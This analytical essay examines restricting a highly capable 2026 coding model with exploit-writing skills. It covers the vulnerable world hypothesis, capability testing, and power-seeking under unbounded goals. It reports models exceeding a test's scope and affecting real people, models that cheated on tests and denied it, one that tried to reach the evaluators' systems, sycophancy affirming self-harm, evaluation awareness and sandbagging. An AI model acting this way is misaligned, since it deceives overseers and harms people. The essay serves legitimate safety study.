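# Restricting economically useful AI with catastrophic potential to a few holders

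## Why a useful AI system may be too dangerous to spread

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then write software, analyse documents and carry out research for paying customers. A few of them could also help a person, a company or a state cause catastrophic harm. Developers and governments can respond by restricting who may run such a system and which of its functions other people may use, and by making it harder for anyone else to steal it or build another. These restrictions deprive people without access of something useful, and they become less effective as other developers reach the same abilities.

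In April 2026, the American company Anthropic kept a model named Claude Mythos Preview off general sale and let a group of partner organisations use it for defence. It was a general-purpose model that was very good at writing code, and testing showed that it could also find flaws in widely used software and write exploits, the programs that use such flaws to break in. Anthropic's public announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), ranks the new generation of models above "all but the most skilled humans" at this work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, these cyber skills were the main reason for the restriction, which the company's own safety policy did not require. Outsiders have since confirmed a large improvement in writing exploits, though Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found the improvement in finding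 flaws harder to establish.

Anthropic had not trained Claude Mythos Preview to exploit software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, attribute this ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Both tasks require working out what software does with input its author never expected. The model also took little skill to use. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it in the evening for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

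### The basic terms

Mythos Preview is dual-use, meaning it can serve ordinary, beneficial purposes and also cause serious harm. Its skill at attacking programs was a latent capability until somebody asked it to attack one. A latent capability is something a system could do under other prompts, tools, training or goals but does not show in ordinary use, such as when a customer asks for a web page.

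A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. A closed model, such as Mythos Preview, stays on machines that the developer controls or rents, and customers can use it only through a service. A holder is a person or organization that controls a system and can decide how it is used. Anthropic is a holder of Mythos Preview, but a bank that sends the model code to check is only a user, because Anthropic can cut off its access.

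A decisive advantage is a lead large enough that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. People disagree about whether AI could ever provide one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case that it could in two steps. First, AI systems take over AI research, so whoever is slightly ahead improves faster and the gap keeps growing. Second, the leader uses its systems to develop weapons and defences until it can easily disarm everyone else. Some people accept the first step but doubt that anyone could control such a system, and they expect human extinction or permanent disempowerment instead. Others think AI will replace a great deal of labour but leave the balance of power roughly unchanged.

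Two objections concern how much restriction can achieve. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a very advanced system might overwhelm rivals who have today's AI but still fail against rivals a few months behind, and no large lead can form if well-resourced states can steal the weights. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds the harder condition that a leader facing a nuclear power would have to undermine its threat of retaliation. Mythos Preview came nowhere near meeting that condition. The open question is how strongly AI research can speed itself up, because a lead of months matters a great deal if progress compounds but little if it is steady.

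### Why commercial value makes restriction harder

A model that writes and repairs software has customers in every industry, whereas a nuclear warhead has only a few possible buyers, all governments, and no industry loses income when a state bans private sales. Anthropic charged its partners $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million returned, and said it eventually aimed to sell models of this class at scale. It also expected others to have the capability soon. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was finishing a similar model, also for a small set of companies.

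*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that each company is better off speeding up, whatever its competitors do. If they hold back, it may capture the market by speeding up, and if they speed up, it may lose its place by holding back. Even companies that would prefer everyone to slow down therefore speed up. The argument holds only if the prize for being first is very large, and it leaves out costs that fall on the company itself, such as lawsuits after a disaster. The events of April 2026 fit it only in part, since Anthropic and OpenAI both chose limited release, though neither stopped building stronger models. Companies seem able to put off selling a model for a while, but they find it much harder to stop developing new ones.

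Keeping a model off the market can also be profitable. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a company may gain most by using its best system internally to automate the work of its AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive. Anyone judging a restriction should therefore ask what the holder is doing with the model while it is restricted.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The general problem predates Mythos Preview. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back once it is drawn.

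Bostrom's main thought experiment starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could not persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If a government closed the physics departments, every expelled student would wonder why, and scientists abroad would find the method on their own. Confiscating the materials would mean getting rid of all the world's glass and batteries. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with ruined cities and severe surveillance.

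Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. Second, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many actors follow self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident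 that it is false.

He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few who want it can cause it | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker |
| 2b | Very many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the damage adds up | A much worse form of global warming |
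| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated actors would go ahead with it | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

AI that empowers individuals belongs under Type 1, where the danger depends on both how easy the destructive act is and how much damage it does. A technology that lets five semi-skilled people build one small nuclear bomb in a year may not threaten civilisation, but it would if they could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions. AI matters because it supplies the skill. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, including trained scientists, whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with sarin gas and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people and had hoped to kill far more. Nielsen worries that advanced AI would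 provide the competence such groups have lacked.

AI that empowers one state or one company fits Bostrom's Type 2a. A state close to a decisive advantage has a reason to use it, and its rivals have a reason to attack first. Companies that race ahead despite a known chance of disaster also fit this type, because Bostrom counts imposing a risk on everyone as a harm in itself. The remaining types are less relevant. Type 2b would cover a profitable use of AI that did a little damage each time. Bostrom guesses that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of annual income might tempt half the world into such an act. Type 0 would cover a dangerous latent capability that every careful tester had missed.

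Confining a system to a few holders directly reduces the danger from individuals. But it can increase the danger from a powerful state or company that holds the system, because few others have it.

Bostrom expects little from secrecy or control of materials as general solutions. He looks instead to strong global governance and very effective preventive policing, which he illustrates with a world where everyone wears a device that sends video and audio for machines to check. He does see a narrower use for restriction. A dangerous technology may at first need special equipment and expertise, so that for some years only a small, identifiable group can use it, and screening that group allows time for other measures. He also notes that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable. Mythos Preview fits this description fairly well, because software makers can patch flaws. Carlini and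 colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the end, after a transition that may be "tumultuous". The stakes during that transition are high. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most of the company's partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. That is still far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation, so on this evidence Mythos Preview is a grey ball.

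### Hanson's doubts and Nielsen's hidden dangers

The economist Robin Hanson answered an early version of the paper in a 2018 post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything else, though many people in technology believe they are. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who held that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar. Citing the lawyers' warning that bad cases make bad law, Hanson also argues that unlikely extremes are a poor guide to policy, particularly when stronger government has unlikely extremes of its own. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger government because he considers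 them well known, but Hanson thinks new ones remain to be found.

The complaint about downsides seems right, and it applies to anyone who proposes to concentrate a powerful technology among a few holders. The missing trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because the record of past weapons is a poor guide to a capability that arrives all at once. Nielsen's work gives reasons to expect that some capabilities will arrive that way.

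In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen recalls Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not take part in the reaction. Excellent scientists had missed a danger latent in nature. Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands under a thin inert coating. Fire would be almost unknown there until the inhabitants learned enough chemistry to start one with a little oxygen and a strong spark. It would then burn the sand and spread across the surface. Nielsen has not checked the example with detailed calculations, but the argument does not depend on the chemistry. Knowledge that looks harmless can make a catastrophe easy to cause, and nobody can tell beforehand which knowledge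 will do so.

Nielsen argues that something this dangerous could be easy to make and still never have happened by accident, because accidents produce only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of matter. Someone who understands matter can search directly for the dangerous ones. A system that speeds up science would speed up both that search and the search for cures, because a deep enough understanding of nature is dual-use. This doesn't show that a black ball exists. But Nielsen describes a continuum between a vulnerable world and a friendly one, and that is enough to justify caution about a system whose abilities surprised its makers.

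### Four things to restrict

A developer or government that wants to limit a system to a few holders can restrict the model itself, access to its functions, the knowledge of how to make it, or the inputs needed to make it. Each requires different measures, and those measures fail in different ways.

Restricting the model itself means guarding the weights. Anyone who obtains a copy becomes a holder, and no one can recall that copy. Safeguards trained into the model then offer little protection. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent a few hundred dollars on further training to make an openly available language model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

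Access is easier to adjust when the developer keeps the weights and answers requests itself, because it can monitor, refuse or withdraw the service. Bostrom proposes the same arrangement for biology, with a few closely monitored companies making DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. By October 2026 Anthropic was sorting security professionals into three levels of access to its models. The weakness of this arrangement is that the holder must tell good requests from bad ones, and defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing.

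Knowledge includes a model's architecture and training methods, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* lists alongside the weights as things a spy could steal. It also includes the fact that something is possible. Anthropic faced the same dilemma as Szilard when it withheld Mythos Preview, because explaining its decision told every competitor that improving a model's general coding also improves its skill at exploits.

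For AI, the inputs are mainly specialised chips, electricity, data and skilled people. Nuclear history suggests that control of inputs can hold after secrecy has failed. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, once said he knew a method so simple that he did not want to describe it. Nielsen recounts that the remark prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own, but they lacked fissile material. Control of inputs weakens whenever someone finds a cheaper way to make the product, which is why Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers. It also does little against theft, since a thief who has the weights needs only enough chips to run the model.

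To restrict a model, a developer first has to find out what it can already do, and then judge what it could do in pursuit of a goal that more resources or more control would always help it reach. Only then does it make sense to choose the holders and decide who will hold them to account. The holders have to give customers the useful functions without the dangerous ones, guard the weights, and keep rivals from using the model's answers to train a copy, while governments control the supply of chips. The holders also need a realistic estimate of how long secrets known to many people will last. Government orders and agreements between states are needed where one company's choices are not enough. Others will probably get the capability eventually, so the last step is to use the time before they do.

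## Testing what a system can already do

A developer needs evidence of what a model can do before deciding who may have it. This evidence is easiest to get in computer security, because an exploit either works or fails and testers can try it on a disposable machine. In biology, testers rely on harmless stand-ins because nobody should build something dangerous to see whether it works. In every field, the evidence is less reliable if the model can recognise a test.

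### From a harm to a threshold

The procedure has six steps, whatever the danger:

1. Name the harm and the person who would cause it. "Cyber risk" is too vague to test. "Someone with no security training takes over a company's network" fixes both the attacker's skill and the outcome.
2. Break the harm into the tasks the attacker must complete, such as finding a weak machine, stealing passwords and moving on to the next machine. A model that fails at one of them may still be dangerous if the attacker can get that step done another way.
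3. Build a test for each task, and at least one long test that joins them together, since a model may manage every step separately and lose its way in the sequence.
4. Elicit the model's best performance, with good prompts, tools, repeated attempts and sometimes further training. Testers usually switch off the safeguards too, because a thief with the weights would do the same.
5. Compare the result with what experts can do and with what existing tools already offer. The case for restriction depends on what the model adds.
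6. Decide which result would lead to restriction, and write it down before the tests begin, while nobody knows what it will cost.

A test result means little without a description of how the test was run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, recommends that evaluators document the version of the system, the test environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk. The assumptions deserve the closest reading, because a test on a simulated network is evidence about real networks only if they hold.

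The test environment also needs to be sealed off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked a later model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it then did by default, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

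### The British cyber tests

One of AISI's two kinds of cyber test consists of narrow, self-contained exercises, such as working out what a compiled program does or breaking into a website. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model had a 73 per cent success rate on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025.

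To track progress, AISI converts such results into a time horizon. It assigns each task the time a human expert would need, then estimates how long a task a given model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, the horizon was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, then cut the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend, and AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a steeper trend.

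The estimate is weakest for the longest tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite can't show where it would start to fail. AISI also timed real experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. But the trend before Mythos Preview doesn't depend on any one model, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. Software engineering results from METR, a non-profit evaluator, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. I trust the direction and rough speed of this trend much more than any single model's horizon.

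The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from beginning to end without human help. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network and takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in training, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

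Both ranges were easier than a real target. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with a foothold inside. AISI said that its results did not show how models would fare against defended systems. By December 2026, it had partly addressed that limitation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, still simulated, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find their own. With their cyber safeguards off, the two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

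### Why a score is a lower bound

A test score is a lower bound on a model's capability, because a model may fail a task that it could complete with a better prompt, more tools or more time. Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harmful behaviour. A model could behave worse than testers observe, so they conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. One of their examples is from April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations missed GPT-4o's excessive flattery, which led the model to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

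AISI's methods show how far a score can understate what a model can do. To measure time horizons, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold, the surrounding program that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The token limit keeps models comparable over the years. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. On the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects performance to keep improving beyond that, so an attacker with the money to exceed these limits could get better results than the tests show.

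The tools a model is given can affect its test results as much as the budget. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports on tests by XBOW, a company that sells simulated attacks to find its clients' weaknesses. Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at reading source code, but its results suffered more when it lost access to the running system than when it lost the code. This was true even when the flaw lay purely in the code, so a tester who supplied only the code would have underestimated the model.

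Further training raises the lower bound on capability again, as the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview suggest. The newer checkpoint's three extra successes in ten attempts could be luck, but it also solved a range that the older one had failed to solve. These gains differ too much in kind to support a standard allowance for future improvement, such as "assume the model will be twice as good in a year". A holder has to test again after each substantial change to the model, its tools or its budget. Testers can anticipate some of these changes by using versions trained without refusals or by slightly altering the weights. They have little choice but to do so for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it.

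A score can also be too high if the model cheated. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI had misconfigured one test, making it impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Testers therefore need to read the record of each success before they count it. They should also keep records of the cheating, since trying to break into the testers' computers is evidence of a cyber capability.

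### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research group, responded by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

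The critics' reading of the scores had some basis. Some comparisons used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated. The best models already scored about as high as these tests allowed, so a gap between two strong models could not show up. The gap appeared on newer, harder benchmarks. The two intervals still overlap, so the size of the lead is less certain than its existence.

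Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits, so Epoch AI had to use indirect evidence of how well it finds flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April 2026 and by 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, and such spending might have produced much of the rise with an older model. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over the code.

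The curl result shows why testers should compare a model with existing tools as well as with human experts. Mythos Preview was excellent at finding flaws compared with a person, but it added little to what the curl project already had. XBOW found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money. Mythos Preview did raise fewer false alarms than earlier models and judge better which flaws were serious, which saves defenders a lot of work. The case for restricting it rests on its ability to exploit flaws, and the critics would have had a point if Anthropic had restricted it for its skill at finding them.

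### A trial with novices

In cyber tests the model carries out the attack itself. For biological weapons the worry is usually that a model would guide a person, who then has to do delicate work by hand. Testers call the difference between what people achieve with and without the model "uplift". The only direct way to measure it is to give some people the model, withhold it from others and compare their results.

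*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Half, chosen at random, had only the internet. The others also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, the smaller systems that block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used the models.

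Access to the models made no statistically significant difference. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The models seemed to help with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded against 55.3 per cent of those without, but the gap fell just short of significance. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps of almost every task. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit.

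The researchers had also planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish the core tasks. Far fewer did, so the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't establish that there was no difference, although the pooled estimate does make a very large average benefit unlikely.

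The same kinds of model had outperformed experts on written tests of biology. Hong and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap. Experts write the questions in such tests, in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask. The models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and the novices had no way to tell when an answer was wrong. Some of the work also depends on manual and visual skill, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Practice with the models did not obviously help either, since the novices who used them most did no better at growing cells.

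The trial tested systems that are now well over a year old, so it should not reassure anyone about the models of late 2026. Its authors also warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder. It also left out trained scientists, specialised biology tools and laboratory automation, all of which could make a model more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers can no longer use their own tests to rule out a high risk of biological misuse. The trial does establish that nobody can work out a model's uplift from written test scores without also testing people in a laboratory.

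A cyber score also does not directly predict damage, because a real attacker has to choose a target, get past people who are watching and profit from the break-in without being caught. But in a cyber range the model does the work it would do in an attack, so the gap between the score and real damage is much smaller.

### Repeated attempts and rare failures

Low success rates can be misleading, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

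1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model writes a working exploit in 3 per cent of attempts, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.97^100, or about 5 per cent. An attacker who tries 100 times therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A tester who ran the task once would probably have recorded a failure.

The formula holds only if the attacker can recognise a success and the 3 per cent rate applies to the task at hand. Recognising success is easy with an exploit but hard with a recipe for a pathogen, because each wrong answer takes weeks in the laboratory. An average of 3 per cent over many tasks might mean that the model always succeeds on three tasks in a hundred and never on the others, in which case repeated attempts would not improve the chance of success on any task. Testers should therefore run each task many times and report the results for each task separately.

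A safeguard that never fails in testing may still fail in use. If a safeguard with a true failure rate of 1 per cent were tested 300 times, it would have a 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, chance of passing every trial. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, 300 passes therefore cannot exclude a failure rate near 1 per cent, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3/n, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. These estimates also assume that users behave like the testers, whereas attackers look for a weak spot and then use it repeatedly.

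The same arithmetic applies to small tests of capability. Before the newer Mythos Preview, every model had failed "Cooling Tower" in all ten attempts. Ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 per cent, close to the 3-in-10 result that drew so much attention.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this arithmetic assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. That may not hold if the model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called test awareness or evaluation awareness. Such a model may behave better than usual in a test of conduct, or deliberately do worse in a test of capability, which researchers call sandbagging.

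Test awareness is now common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's figure of about 29 per cent of transcripts for Mythos Preview. The two figures come from different tests, so they do not measure a trend.

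A model can also consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic has tried to measure how often models do act on it, by looking inside them for signs that awareness of a test shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) notes that the company found such signs in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema's criticism, which seems fair, is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. With a figure like AISI's 96 per cent, testers also have very few cases in which the model did not raise the possibility, so they can hardly compare those cases with the rest.

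The evidence on sandbagging is thinner. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, AISI knew at the start of the year that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but had no evidence that they attempted it spontaneously. Those findings predate every Mythos model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and may recognise tests more often.

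Testers can partly guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, by removing cues that reveal the test, monitoring the model for suspicious behaviour during it, and training the model briefly on the task. A sudden jump in score after brief training would suggest that the model already had the ability. Sandbagging is a smaller worry when a model has already scored high, since a working exploit is harder to fake than a failure. It matters most when a developer wants to cite a low score as a reason for wide release.

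### Where to set the threshold

Because tests can't rule a capability out, a developer that waits for proof of danger will tend to restrict a model too late. For biology and cyber attack, several developers have in effect moved to a different standard, and ask whether their tests can still rule out a high risk. This standard is safer, but as models improve and tests saturate, fewer results can rule out a high risk. A developer that followed the standard strictly would end up restricting nearly every strong model, including some that add little to what an attacker already has. Avoiding this requires harder tests and trials of uplift, both of which are slow and expensive.

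The threshold also depends on whether the developer can undo a mistake. A developer can withdraw a closed model from customers if later tests go badly, so it can tolerate more doubt when releasing one than when publishing weights.

A written threshold can still miss the capability that matters, as Anthropic's policy did with the cyber skills of Mythos Preview. Companies also change their thresholds. According to Bengio and colleagues, some have recently revised their safety frameworks when models crossed earlier thresholds or when new regulations took effect. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for two dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may revise a threshold to correct a poorly chosen one or to avoid an expensive restriction. Outsiders can tell which only if the company publishes the old threshold,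 the test result and the new threshold together.

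## Judging what a system could do with an unbounded objective

A cyber range exercise ends when the model has taken over the network, and a coding task ends when the program works. Such tests show how well a model plans towards a goal with a natural end. They show much less about how it would plan towards an unbounded objective, such as earning as much money as possible, where more resources or control always help and no level of success is enough.

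A system uses the same planning ability on a small task as on an unbounded objective. It looks for the next step that would help, anticipates obstacles and obtains whatever is missing. On a small task it soon runs out of steps worth taking, but with an unbounded objective there is always another one, and money, computers and freedom from interruption help with nearly all of them. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of an AI told to filter spam. A weak system would sort messages, but a very powerful one could also meet the goal by shutting down the internet.

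An unbounded objective can come from a system's holder as well as from the model itself. A company that wants the largest possible profit, or a state that wants the largest possible military lead, already has such an objective and can give it to any system able to pursue it. A developer judging a system has to consider what it would do for a holder who removed every limit that applies to ordinary customers.

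### Four kinds of limit

A designer can limit a system's payoff, effort, time or domain. The table shows each limit applied to a planner whose task is to make ten items.

| Limit | What it caps | In the ten-item task | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | How much success can count for | Ten items score 1, and an eleventh adds nothing | Endless effort to make success more certain |
| Effort | Resources used or side effects caused | Each extra machine lowers the score | Anything the penalty does not count |
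| Time | The period whose results count | Only items finished by Friday score | Fast and drastic action before Friday |
| Domain | Where the system can act | The planner controls one workshop | Effects that people or software carry outside |

Limiting the payoff from a goal does not necessarily limit the effort a system will put into it. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12* summarises the standard example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. An agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips has apparently made them. It could stop, but it would gain slightly more by checking that there really are ten, and then by checking again with better instruments. This checking could justify any amount of equipment.

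### The ten-item planner

Suppose a planner scores 1 if it makes ten items and 0 otherwise. Its one machine gives it a 0.99 chance of success. A second machine would let it replace faulty items and raise the chance to 0.999. If getting a second machine doesn't lower its score, the planner will get one.

Now suppose each extra machine carries a penalty of 0.01. With the second machine, the expected score is 0.999 − 0.01 = 0.989, which is less than 0.99, so the planner stops.

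Without the penalty, the planner would not stop at two machines either. If every further machine cuts the chance of failure to a tenth, the third adds 0.0009, the fourth adds 0.00009, and so on. Together these gains can never exceed 0.01, because the score cannot exceed 1. But each gain is above zero, so the planner always does better by taking one more machine, however many it already has.

The planner takes another machine whenever

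(increase in the chance of success) × (value of success) > penalty.

A penalty of 0.01 was enough here because only 0.01 was left to gain. A penalty of 0.001 would let the planner take one extra machine, and a penalty of one in a million would let it take four. The value of success matters just as much. If ten items scored 10 instead of 1, the second machine would be worth 0.09 and the planner would take it despite the original penalty. A designer who raises the reward without raising the penalty loosens the limit on effort, perhaps without noticing.

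Scoring every item removes the limit. If each item scores 1 and a machine makes 1,000 of them, another machine adds 1,000 to the score and subtracts 0.01. The planner uses the same method as when it stopped at ten, but now it takes every machine that would produce more than a hundredth of an item.

Someone who watched only the penalised planner could not tell it from a planner with no use for more machines, because both make ten items and stop. Ordinary commercial use of AI hides the same difference, because customers pay for each token, sessions time out and budgets run out. Good behaviour under those limits is weak evidence of how a system would behave without them. A penalty also works only on what it counts, so the planner incurs no penalty for a machine that somebody else pays for.

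### Systems that stop at "good enough"

A system could be designed to stop once its results are good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing and thought people do it all the time. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that such a design may offer little protection.

Armstrong's satisficer acts until its expected score reaches a target. If the target is nine paperclips, it can stop once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. A maximiser always chooses the action with the highest expected score, while a satisficer sometimes chooses a lower one. The expected score U is therefore at least as high with a maximiser at work:

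E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists).

A satisficer that can rewrite its own program could meet its target by turning itself into a maximiser, which might be simpler than working out a complicated plan.

A reader supplied a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she would average only 8.5. If she became a maximiser before the toss, she would turn down the nine to get ten, which would raise her average to nine and meet her target.

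The argument shows that becoming a maximiser is sometimes an acceptable move for a satisficer, but not that a satisficer would usually make it. A satisficer whose present plan already meets the target has no reason to change. However, many actions may be good enough, and the target doesn't determine which one the system takes. The system might build a separate maximising machine to do the work, and that machine might carry on after the satisficer had stopped.

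A target for the average result would also allow an absurd gamble with one chance in 10^100 of making 10^101 paperclips, because the average is ten. A designer can exclude this gamble by counting no more than nine paperclips in any outcome, but that produces a maximiser with a limited payoff, which is the same as the ten-item planner.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the intuition that power helps with most goals into a theorem. Their model of the world has a finite number of states, and the agent's actions move it from one to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward. They define the power of a state s as the average, over many reward functions, of the best the agent could do from there:

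POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

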